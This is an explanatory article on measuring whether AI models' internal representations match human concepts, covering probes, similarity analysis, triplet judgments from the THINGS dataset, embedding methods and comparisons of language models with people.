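# Measuring whether a model's internal representations match human concepts

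## What it means for a model to share a human concept

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. People sort what they find in the same input into kinds, such as dogs, threats or things to eat. Research on representational alignment measures how far these two ways of organising the world agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the question through cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, which have often rediscovered each other's ideas under new names. It describes most studies as having the same five parts: the stimuli that both sides see; the two systems, here a group of people and an AI model; measurements of each system (people's judgments, the model's internal numbers); a table or an arrangement of points built from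 each set of measurements; and a function that reduces the two tables or arrangements to one score. The researcher's choices at each step can change the score.

Whether a model shares human concepts matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Suppose a developer wants a model to avoid harming people, and plans to tie that objective to the model's internal representation of a person. The plan fails if the model has no such representation. If its closest category is something like "whatever speaks in the first person", the objective will cover chatbots and leave out infants. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that what a person values depends on the concepts the person uses, so a machine must learn those concepts correctly before it can learn the person's values. They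 study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their actions, and show that ignoring differences in concepts can lead the machine to systematically wrong conclusions about values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, make the same case for AI systems in general. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an early attempt to act on a concept inside a model directly, in which Zou and colleagues looked for dimensions of a model's activity associated with honesty and then altered that activity to make honest behaviour more common.

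### Concepts and ontologies

No definition of "concept" is universally accepted. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) acknowledge this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* and borrow five criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, and they apply to things in the world. They combine to form thoughts and more complex concepts, as "gray" and "car" form "gray car." People learn many of them. They are also public, which for Fodor means that two people who share a concept have literally the same type of concept in their heads.

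For measurement, a concept can be defined more loosely as a kind, property or relation that someone can apply to new cases, such as *dog*, *striped* or *heavier than*. An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations into which a person or a model divides the world, and ontological match is the degree to which a model's ontology matches a human one. A marine biologist and a four-year-old both talk about whales, but the child may classify them as fish. Fodor's last condition requires a yes or no on whether the two share the concept *whale*, whereas ontological match allows the answer "mostly". All the scores that researchers compute are graded, and even the highest score would not amount to identity in Fodor's sense.

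### From a stimulus to an activation matrix

A network consists of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and each number is the activation of one unit. A layer's representation of a stimulus is the vector of its activations for that stimulus. Recording the D units of one layer for N stimuli gives an activation matrix with N rows, one per stimulus, and D columns, one per unit. If "dog" is row 1, the entry in row 1, column 412 is the activation of unit 412 when the model received "dog". *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the same setup.

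Building the activation matrix is more complicated for language models because they split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer holds a separate vector for each token. A twelve-token sentence in a layer 4,096 units wide produces a 12 by 4,096 table, but the activation matrix has only one row of 4,096 numbers for that sentence. Researchers therefore have to choose how to reduce the table to a single row.

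If the stimulus is one word in a sentence, the natural choice is the vector at that word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this in every layer. Where a model splits the word into pieces, it uses the last piece, because earlier work suggests that word-level meaning ends up there. For whole sentences, most researchers either take the vector of the last token or average over all the tokens, a step called pooling. Using the last token is reasonable because many language models process text from left to right, so only the final position has access to the entire sentence. Attention, which moves information between tokens, can gather much of the sentence there, but it isn't guaranteed to. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) compares the last token, the average and a concatenation of all the token vectors, and reports that the average gave the best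 agreement between sentences and their translations. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), where the stimuli are verbal descriptions of color chips, averaging and taking the maximum behave alike across model families, while last-token vectors can be unstable and vary with the model.

The size of the effect depends on the concept. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three open models, holding the texts, the layer and the rest of the procedure fixed. It scored each rule by the probability that a simple classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764, a gap of only 0.016, but these averages include six concepts so easy that every rule scored above 0.90 on them. On moderately difficult concepts, the gap ranged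 from 0.042 to 0.113.

Choosing the layer on principle is harder. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, note that no general framework identifies which part of a model carries human-like knowledge of meaning across model families. They avoided the problem by asking 77 models questions about similarity and analysing the answers. Researchers who do use activations often try many layers and keep the one that fits best. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) selects both the layer and the pooling rule by how well they predict brain activity, and finds that the middle layers usually predict it best. This is a sensible way to find where a match is strongest, but it overestimates how strong the match is, because the best score among thirty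 layers is partly due to chance. Testing the chosen layer on stimuli that were not used to select it corrects for this. Agarwal avoided a related bias by using plain averaging to pick each model's layer, so that the layer was not chosen to suit a favoured rule. The rules and concepts ranked in nearly the same order at the other layers tested.

### Comparing relations instead of codes

Each column of a model's activation matrix holds the responses of one unit, and human judgments have nothing that corresponds to a particular column. Even two networks with the same design will generally differ in what a given unit responds to if they were trained from different random starting points. Klabunde and colleagues list changes to an activation matrix that many researchers regard as harmless, including reordering the columns and rotating the whole cloud of points. Both leave every distance between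 stimuli unchanged, though the individual numbers may all change. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tried to test network models against brain recordings. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes the difficulty of deciding which unit of a model should correspond to which recording channel.

In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. An isomorphism is a match that preserves structure. In a first-order isomorphism, an object would resemble its own representation. Shepard and Chipman looked instead for a second-order isomorphism, in which the relations among objects match the relations among their representations. The same idea applies to two systems that represent the same objects, such as people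 and a model. Researchers can measure how different each pair of stimuli is for each system, put the results in a table called a dissimilarity matrix, and compare the two tables. The tables have the same rows and columns whatever the systems are made of.

Such a match can be loose, with items that differ for one system also differing for the other. It is tighter if each item has the same nearest neighbour in both systems, and tighter still if both rank the distances between all pairs of items in the same order. With enough items, that ranking alone determines the arrangement of the points almost completely, apart from their position, orientation and overall size.

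In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) show that relations can agree when codes do not. In a small open language model, they obtained a vector for each of 18 words and phrases about water (*ice*, *slush*, *boiling water*) and for each of a range of temperatures. They took differences within each set, such as the step from icy water to boiling water and the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, and tested whether the water steps resembled one another in the same pattern as the temperature steps. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when the labels were shuffled. (The shuffled average is above zero because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other under any labelling.) Yet matching water and temperature steps pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, where 1 means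 the same direction and 0 a right angle. Comparing the vectors directly would have suggested that the model kept the two subjects apart. Both sets came from one model, so the experiment does not test a match with human concepts, but it shows why a mismatch in codes is weak evidence of a mismatch in structure.

### Four things "the model has the concept" can mean

The claim that a model has the human concept *dog* could mean any of four things, and evidence for one can leave the others unresolved.

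The most modest claim is that information about the concept can be read out of the model. Researchers test this with a concept probe, a small classifier trained to predict a human label from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual inference that if the classifier does well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. The probe estimates the mutual information between activations X and label Y, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. This is a low bar, because something can carry information that is never used. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, though nobody navigating by the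 map uses that information.

A different claim is that the similarities between items match, so that dogs lie near wolves and far from trucks for the model as they do for people. Three methods test this claim. In triplet tasks, a person or model picks the odd one out of three items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two dissimilarity matrices, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two activation matrices through the inner products among their rows. All three rely on second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among items in one system and those in the other. A successful probe does not show that the similarities match, because it needs only one direction that separates dogs from everything else, and the items can be arranged in any way along the thousands of remaining directions. A high similarity score also does not show that a model can tell dogs from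 wolves, because a broad split between animals and vehicles can be enough to produce it.

Another claim is that the model's representation has the same function as the human concept. Yetman offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) had made a similar proposal. Testing such conditions calls for interventions, in which researchers change the representation and check whether behaviour changes as the concept would predict. Model stitching also tests function. It feeds one model's activations, through a simple map, into the later layers of another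 and checks whether the second model still performs. It bears on the human case only indirectly, because nobody can stitch a network to a person.

Lovering and Pavlick's experiment shows how a concept can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. They made 18 classes of synthetic image, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge, and ran several vision networks on them. Simple classifiers could recognise the same ingredient across different classes from the networks' activations. Lovering and Pavlick then erased the direction in the activations that best separated one ingredient from its alternatives. If the networks' labels depended on that ingredient, accuracy should have fallen to chance for the classes that contained it and held steady for the rest. The results fell short of this, perhaps partly because the erasure method removes only what a linear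 classifier can find, and they applied it only once. Agarwal found a similar gap in language models, where vectors that detected a concept well often did little to make it more frequent in generated text when added to the activations. Agarwal reads this as a fundamental limit of the representations, which seems too strong because a poor intervention would produce the same result.

The remaining claim is about reference, the relation between a representation and the things in the world that it is about. A model might learn from photographs in which dogs and wolves always stand on grass and vehicles on tarmac. A probe for *animal* would succeed, the similarities would look human, and erasing the relevant direction would ruin the model's labels, even if the representation tracked the ground. None of the methods above measures reference directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that comparing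 similarities leaves open whether two representations capture the same information about the world, and Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent features of the wider world or only features of text. Philosophers disagree about what fixes reference, but experiments can at least test whether a representation tracks the animal or the ground, for example by showing the model a dog on tarmac.

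### A four-item example

The methods are easier to follow on numbers small enough to check by hand. The following data are invented. Model A has two units in the layer of interest, and its activation matrix for four stimuli is:

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 0 | 2 |
| car | 6 | 0 |
| truck | 6 | 3 |

A group of people rated how different the members of each pair are, with higher numbers for greater difference. Their averages form this dissimilarity matrix:

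| | dog | wolf | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| **wolf** | 2 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| **car** | 9 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| **truck** | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Each row of the first table can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with the animals on the left edge and the vehicles six units to the right. The model's unit 1 may respond to vehicles, but with only four stimuli, it could just as well respond to metal, wheels or tarmac.

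In the human table, dog and wolf are 2 apart and wolf and truck are 7 apart, but dog and truck are 10 apart, which is more than the other two distances combined. No arrangement of four points, in any number of dimensions, could reproduce these numbers exactly, because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. An arrangement could still put all six pairs in the right order.

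## Collecting human similarity judgments

In the invented example of dog, wolf, car and truck, people rated how different the members of each pair are. Psychologists often collect real data this way. The task is easy to explain, and each person gives a graded answer for every pair they see. The drawback is the number of ratings needed, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database* estimates that one person needs 5 to 10 minutes to rate the 66 pairs of a 12-item set. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used ratings from 1 to 9 for photographs of 360 rocks. These form 64,620 pairs, most of which had only one or two human ratings.

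Similarity ratings are also unreliable. Two people who find a pair equally similar may rate it 7 and 5, and a person's own standard can drift as they tire. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* notes that people rate each pair relative to the pairs they remember seeing, so fading memory adds noise.

Arranging items on a screen is much faster. Participants drag pictures or words around until similar ones lie close together, and the researcher records the distances. One arrangement of 12 items yields all 66 pairwise distances at once. But four equally dissimilar items cannot all lie at equal distances from one another on a flat screen, and *Audio-Tokens* points out that a two-dimensional layout forces people to ignore some of the ways the items differ. *Inverse MDS* infers the dissimilarities from several arrangements rather than one.

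A triplet task uses neither a rating scale nor distances on a screen. In the odd-one-out version, a person who sees dog, wolf and car and picks the car has judged dog and wolf more similar than either of the other two pairs. In the anchored version, the person says whether a dog is more like a wolf or a car, which gives one comparison instead of two. Since nobody gives a number, differences in how people use rating scales cannot distort the data, and researchers can pool choices from thousands of people. But each choice carries little information, so researchers need many of them to estimate graded similarities. Whether people pair two items also depends on the third. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* gives the example of cow and dolphin, which look like an obvious pair beside *music* but not beside *calf*.

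### The THINGS judgments

The largest collection of this kind uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023, *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*) collected odd-one-out choices on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw three photographs without labels and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the object but didn't say what should make it the odd one out. A block of 20 choices paid $0.10, and the median choice took 2.8 seconds.

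Hebart and colleagues paid 14,025 people a total of about $27,600 to make about 5.5 million choices. They then excluded people who answered too fast, repeated the same response too often or gave more than three different ages. This removed 15% of the data and left 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people.

The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and the data cover less than half a percent of them. The researchers drew triplets at random, but made each pair of objects appear about equally often, eight times on average. Eight choices, each with a different third object, are far too few to determine how similar a pair is, so the method also relies on choices about related pairs. For example, choices involving wolves and trucks help estimate the similarity of dogs and trucks.

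### From choices to coordinates

An embedding does this sharing. It gives every object a list of coordinates, and a fitting procedure adjusts the coordinates until they predict the choices. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, introduced the method most often used with THINGS, sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE). Each object i has a weight x_if on each dimension f, and no weight can be negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights:

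S_ij = Σ_f x_if · x_jf

Two objects therefore become similar by sharing a property, never by both lacking one. The model turns similarities into choices with the formula

P(i and j are the pair) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

where k is the odd one out. Suppose there are two dimensions, *animal* and *part of home life*, and dog has weights (1.5, 1), wolf (1.5, 0) and car (0, 1). The similarities are 2.25 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for wolf and car. Their exponentials are 9.49, 2.72 and 1, so the model predicts that 72% of people will pick the car, 21% the wolf and 8% the dog.

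Fitting runs this in reverse. Zheng and colleagues gave every object random weights on 90 dimensions and repeatedly adjusted them to raise

Σ_t log P(choice t) − λ Σ_i Σ_f x_if

The first term favors weights that make the observed choices probable. The second penalizes every unit of weight, so a weight stays above zero only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty, which makes the embedding sparse. The researchers set λ by how well the resulting embedding predicted held-out choices, then discarded dimensions whose weights had shrunk to almost zero. An early set of 1.45 million choices yielded 49 dimensions, and a typical object had non-zero weights on 14 of them.

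Averaging the predicted probability of each pair over all possible third objects gives a similarity table. Zheng and colleagues tested such similarities on 48 objects. They collected judgments on every triplet of these objects, refitted the model without any triplet that contained two or more of them, and compared the predicted similarities with the measured ones. The correlation was 0.90, so the model can estimate how similar two objects are from triplets that don't include both.

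Researchers name the dimensions by looking at the objects with the highest weights, and many are easy to name. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, which applies SPoSE to videos of actions, 21 new participants rated videos on the 28 dimensions found, and similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the model's. People can evidently use such dimensions once they see them. The number of dimensions is less certain. With the full 4.70 million choices, Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions instead of 49, partly because mixtures such as *plant-related* and *green* split into separate dimensions. Overall accuracy did not rise, but predictions of similarity within categories improved. According to *VICE* (2022), which introduces a successor to SPoSE, between 6 and 11 dominant dimensions per object account for most of its predictive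 performance. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, warn that too few dimensions can merge distinct properties and too many can split coherent ones. It would therefore be a mistake to read 66 as the number of dimensions in the human concept of an object.

Ordinal embedding starts from a different picture. Each item is a point in space, and the judgment "i is more like j than like k" means that i lies closer to j. The procedure places the points at random, computes how probable each judgment would be given the distances, and moves the points to make the observed judgments more probable. It needs a rule that turns distances into probabilities. One comes from Tamuz et al., in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*. With D for squared distance and μ for a constant that the researcher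 sets, it is

P(i is more like j than k) = (μ + D_ik) / (2μ + D_ij + D_ik)

If the four points of Model A are the trial arrangement, the squared distance from dog is 4 to wolf and 36 to car. With μ = 1, the rule gives a probability of 37/42, or 88%, that a person will judge dog to be more like wolf than car. A logistic rule, 1 / (1 + exp(D_ij − D_ik)), makes that answer almost certain. Fitting the two rules to the same judgments can therefore produce different distances, even where the rules agree on which item is closer.

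The axes of an ordinal embedding have no meaning by themselves, because rotating the whole arrangement leaves every distance unchanged. SPoSE restricts the weights, which makes its axes interpretable. This difference matters less when comparing relations among items. Studdiford and colleagues used the published SPoSE embedding for people and ordinal embeddings for their models, and report that the two methods recover comparable structure.

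### How many triplets are enough

Studdiford and colleagues took 128 of the THINGS objects and found that 30 dimensions captured over 95% of the variance in the human embedding. They then needed to know how many judgments to collect from each model. Their main text prints the formula n · d · log2(n)², for n items in d dimensions, and a minimum of 26,900. The two don't fit together. Since log2(128) is 7, the formula without the square gives

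128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880

and with the square it gives 188,160, more than five times the 35,000 judgments they collected per model. Their appendix has the unsquared version and cites Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, who indeed find that the number of triplets must scale like dn log n. The square looks like a slip. Studdiford and colleagues also held back a fifth of the judgments for checking, which leaves 28,000 for fitting, just above the minimum.

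The estimate of 26,880 triplets is only a rule of thumb. Jain and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly with the square root of dn log n divided by the number of triplets, so halving the error takes four times the data. They do not prove that 26,880 is enough, and with the constants from their theorem, the guaranteed error at that size is larger than the largest possible error. Using base 2 for the logarithm is also a convention, and the natural logarithm would give about 18,600. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) argues that the true requirement can be much smaller and need not grow with the number of dimensions, provided the points stay within a region of fixed size. In practice, a better way to judge whether there are enough triplets is to test whether the embedding predicts judgments left out of the fitting and whether adding data still improves it.

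For the full THINGS set, with 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, the same rule gives 1.3 million triplets. Hebart and colleagues found that predictive accuracy had levelled off by 1.46 million triplets. The agreement may be partly luck, since the theory concerns anchored judgments and distances, but it suggests the rule gives the right order of magnitude.

### The noise ceiling

No predictor will get every choice right, because people disagree. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach given that disagreement. To estimate it for THINGS, researchers had 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe the calculation:

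1. Take one triplet and set one person's answer aside.
2. Find the most common answer among the other 29.
3. Record whether it matches the answer set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the 30 people and all 1,000 triplets, and average.

If 20 people pick the car, 6 the wolf and 4 the dog, then whichever person is left out, the most common choice among the other 29 is "car". It matches the left-out person's choice 20 times out of 30. Over all triplets, the average match rate was 67.8%, compared with one third for random guessing.

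Each person's own vote has to be left out of the majority they are compared with, because including it inflates the agreement. If all 30 people guessed at random, the most popular answer would still get 12 or 13 votes on average, giving a ceiling of about 42% instead of the true 33%. Zheng and colleagues included each person's own vote when they calculated the ceiling for an earlier set, with at least 20 answers per triplet, and got 67.3%. The bias must have been small there, presumably because many triplets have a clear favourite.

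Raw accuracy is meaningful only relative to these two limits. The 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding predicts 64.1% of choices, which is 89% of the way from chance to the ceiling. A model that scores 50% is just under halfway.

The ceiling applies to predictors that give everyone the same answer. Hebart and colleagues also showed people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 trials apart, and found that they repeated their choice 86% of the time. This figure is probably too high because some people will have remembered their first answer. Still, the large gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the apparent noise between people is stable disagreement.

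### What averaging over people hides

SPoSE does not distinguish between one person who wavers and two people who consistently differ. Suppose half the participants group animals by habitat and the other half by anatomy. Asked for the odd one out among dolphin, shark and cow, the first group would pick cow and the second would pick shark. The embedding would then place dolphin between the other two, which matches neither group's judgments. A model that scored poorly against this average might be unlike any participant, or it might closely resemble one of the two groups.

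The THINGS data cannot settle this for individuals, because the average participant made only about 380 choices. A personal embedding of even 128 objects would take roughly 27,000 choices by the rule above, or 21 hours of clicking at the median speed. Comparing groups is more practical, and Hebart and colleagues collected ages partly for that purpose. The data are also limited in scope, since the object list represents American English and the participants were people who do online piecework.

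### Tversky's objection

Averaging is a sampling problem that more data could in principle solve. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky raised a more basic objection to treating similarity as distance. Distance is symmetric and doesn't depend on which other items are present, but human similarity judgments violate both properties. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. When they had to choose the country most like Austria, they tended to pick Sweden if the alternatives were Hungary and Poland, but Hungary if the alternatives were Sweden and Norway.

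The odd-one-out task cannot reveal an asymmetry because no item serves as the reference, and in SPoSE S_ij always equals S_ji. The third object does affect SPoSE's predictions, because it forms competing pairs with the other two. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people might pair tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but not when it is wine, because milk and wine are a closer match. Fixed similarities can account for that example, but not for the Austria case. If the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(S), the odds of choosing Sweden over Hungary depend only on those two countries' similarities to Austria, so replacing Poland with Norway should leave those odds unchanged.

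In 1986, Robert Nosofsky responded by keeping the geometric model but letting context change how much each dimension counts. Squared distance becomes Σ_m w_m (x_im − x_jm)², where the weights w_m depend on the context. Including Poland in the comparison would raise the weight on politics, while including Norway would raise the weight on geography.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this idea to vision models in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. They used data from an experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They formed each triplet from the two chosen images and one rejected image, which they treated as the odd one out, and used the central image as context. Their model computes the similarity of images i and j in context c as x_iᵀ A_c x_j, where the matrix A_c depends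 on the context image and emphasises some directions in the representation over others. In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The model rejects the dog and pairs the two vehicles when it has no context, but rejects the canoe when the context is a deer, as the human participant did.

With representations from the vision model DINOv2, accuracy was 53.6% before fitting, 59.0% after fitting without context and 65.7% after fitting with context. Across the six sets of representations tested, context added between 6.7 and 10 percentage points over fitting alone. This gain is less telling than it looks, because participants were asked to find images similar to the central one, and the predictor without context didn't have that image. Born and colleagues also acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images resemble each other, which no participant judged.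 The result shows that reweighting can capture a context effect when the context is explicit, but not how much context distorts the THINGS judgments, where the only context is a random third object.

Averaging over triplets with a random third object yields something like the similarity of two objects in no particular context. That is a reasonable target, but it favours broad distinctions. The third object is usually unrelated to the other two, so dog and wolf mostly appear with things like staplers, and few triplets require participants to consider how dogs and wolves differ. For finer comparisons, Hebart and colleagues compute similarities only over triplets within one category, such as animals.

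### From object nouns to moral concepts

*THINGSplus* describes every THINGS concept as concrete and picturable, unlike the concepts that matter most for AI alignment, such as harm, consent or honesty. Researchers have applied the triplet method beyond objects, but mostly to other things people can see. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies it to photographs of 200 materials and derives 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their model comparison using 213 emotion words and found that similar factors predicted a human-like result. So the procedure works with abstract words, but moral concepts may be a less compact family than emotion words and harder for people to compare.

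A photograph can represent *dog* because dogs look alike, but acts of consent, such as a signature, a nod or an unlocked door, have little visually in common. To study consent, researchers would have to use words or descriptions of situations. Single words can be ambiguous, and Studdiford and colleagues found that even among their 128 objects, the match between people and models was worse for words with several meanings and better for more concrete words. Descriptions avoid some of this ambiguity, and *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning* shows that people can arrange whole sentences by similarity.

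The open instruction also limits what an embedding can recover, because it captures only the properties people use when they choose. Given descriptions of a patient agreeing to surgery, a patient undergoing it without being asked, and a tenant agreeing to a rent increase, many people would pick the tenant as the odd one out because the other two involve hospitals. If most triplets go that way, consent will barely register as a dimension, even though every participant understands it. Asking which situation differs in whether the people involved agreed would reveal this distinction, but because the researcher supplied the concept, the data could no longer be used to tell whether people would have divided the situations that way unprompted.

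## Giving models the same triplet task

Once people have judged a set of triplets, researchers can get a model's choices on the same triplets in two ways. They can ask the model which item is the odd one out, or they can give it each item separately, record its activations, and count the item outside the pair with the most similar activations as its choice. Asking works even when a developer keeps the model's internals private, but the model has to understand the question. Comparing activations requires access to the internals, but it also works for vision networks that cannot read or write.

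In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models about the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged for THINGS. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take images, so it received each object's name and a short description. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the three photographs side by side, with instructions close to those for human participants. Both models had to answer first and then explain.

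Studdiford and colleagues used the anchored form of the task, giving each model only the names of the objects and telling it to answer with one of them. They argue that giving people and models the same test makes the comparison fair, so that a mismatch reflects the representations and not the method. But the tests weren't quite the same, because the human participants saw photographs while the models read only names. A person who sees a red kettle and a red scarf can pair them by colour, but the words "kettle" and "scarf" don't indicate that both objects are red.

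### From activations to a choice

To predict a choice from activations, a researcher needs a measure of similarity between two activation vectors. A common one is the cosine of the angle between them:

S_ij = x_i · x_j / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* uses the dot product alone to simulate 20 million choices from a vision network. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) prefer the cosine because it nearly always predicts human choices at least as well as the dot product.

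Both measures depend on where the origin lies. In the invented Model A, dog is at (0, 0), wolf at (0, 2) and truck at (6, 3). Dog is closest to wolf, but its dot product with everything is zero, while wolf and truck have a dot product of 6, so a rule based on dot products pairs wolf with truck. Subtracting the average of all four stimuli from each vector fixes this, and truck becomes the odd one out. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction for language models. Their vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, so a direction common to all of them can dominate the cosines.

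The rule so far gives one answer per triplet. To model people, who disagree, researchers turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij / T) / [exp(S_ij / T) + exp(S_ik / T) + exp(S_jk / T)]

This is the choice rule from SPoSE with one addition, the temperature T, which controls how decisive the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for dog and wolf, 0.2 for dog and car, and 0.1 for wolf and car, and T is 0.5. Dividing by T gives 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2, whose exponentials are 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22. The probability that the car is the odd one out is

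6.05 / (6.05 + 1.49 + 1.22) = 0.69

The wolf gets 0.17 and the dog 0.14. At T = 0.1, the car's probability rises above 0.99, and at T = 5 it falls to 0.37, barely above chance. The car stays the most likely choice at every temperature, so T doesn't affect accuracy measured as how often the model's top choice matches the human one. T does matter when researchers fit the model to human choices or simulate choices from it.

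### When answers and activations disagree

Cosine similarity reflects everything a layer encodes, weighted by how strongly each feature varies. Two photographs may score as similar because both show a dark object on a white background. Asking the model about the objects can encourage it to ignore the background, but its answer also depends on how it interprets the question and what it computes after the layer being studied.

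Du and colleagues tried both methods on 48 objects with two open models. The similarities from the two methods correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1, which handles only text, and at 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. For Llama, the methods matched human similarities about equally well (0.51 for asking, 0.49 for activations). For Qwen2-VL, asking did much better (0.70 against 0.42). But the activations came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, whereas its answers drew on the whole model, so the gap may be due more to which part of the model they measured than to the method.

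Schiekiera and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale, with eight language models and 5,000 nouns. In each trial, a model was given one noun and picked the two most related to it from 16 others. Over 313 trials per noun, every other noun appeared once as an option. Two nouns counted as similar if the model tended to pick the same words for both. These similarities correlated at 0.43 on average with the cosine similarities of the same model's activations. The correlation was only 0.18 when the models instead produced their own associations to each noun, so the result depends on how the model is asked.

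For comparison, the average similarities from the other seven models' activations correlated at 0.74 with those from the tested model's activations, so a model's activations resembled other models' activations more than they resembled its own choices. Some of this gap is probably noise, since each pair of nouns appeared together in only one trial. The choices carried some information specific to the model, but adding them to a prediction that already used the other models and two older sets of word vectors raised the explained variance by only about 0.02.

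The best layer also depended on how Schiekiera and colleagues obtained the activations. When they put the noun in a short prompt, such as a question about its meaning, the activations best matched the model's choices about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged activations over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun, the best match was about 72% of the way through. A poor match between human choices and one layer's activations could therefore be due to an unsuitable choice of layer or prompt.

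### What language models answer

Du and colleagues fitted SPoSE to each model's 4.7 million choices, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people. They chose to keep 66 dimensions for each model to match the human embedding, so the identical number is not a finding, although accuracy had levelled off at about 60 dimensions for all three. The table checks the method by showing how well each embedding predicts choices from its own source. It does not yet compare the models with people.

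| Source of choices | Held-out choices predicted | Noise ceiling | Correlation of predicted and measured similarities, 48 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 0.71 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 0.85 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 0.90 |

The models' ceilings come from giving each model the same triplets 14 to 25 times. They are surprisingly low given that Du and colleagues set the models' sampling temperature to 0.01, which should make repeated answers almost identical.

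To compare the models with people, Du and colleagues correlated their dimensions across the 1,854 objects. Of the 66 dimensions, 31 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. They also count 38 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they use a threshold of 0.2 for this, and at that correlation one dimension explains only 4% of the variance in the other. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked. ChatGPT-3.5 separated livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks, where people had broader groupings. ChatGPT-3.5's lack of colour dimensions is unsurprising because it read definitions, but Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimension for red or black.

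Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with brain activity from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people looked at thousands of photographs during fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. These scenes were not among the 1,854 objects, so the researchers first trained predictors to estimate each scene's value on every dimension. They then tested whether scenes with similar estimates also produced similar brain activity. Gemini's dimensions and the human ones matched brain activity better than ChatGPT-3.5's, especially in regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or places. Across the brain, ChatGPT-3.5 reached about 60% of the human embedding's score and Gemini about 85%.

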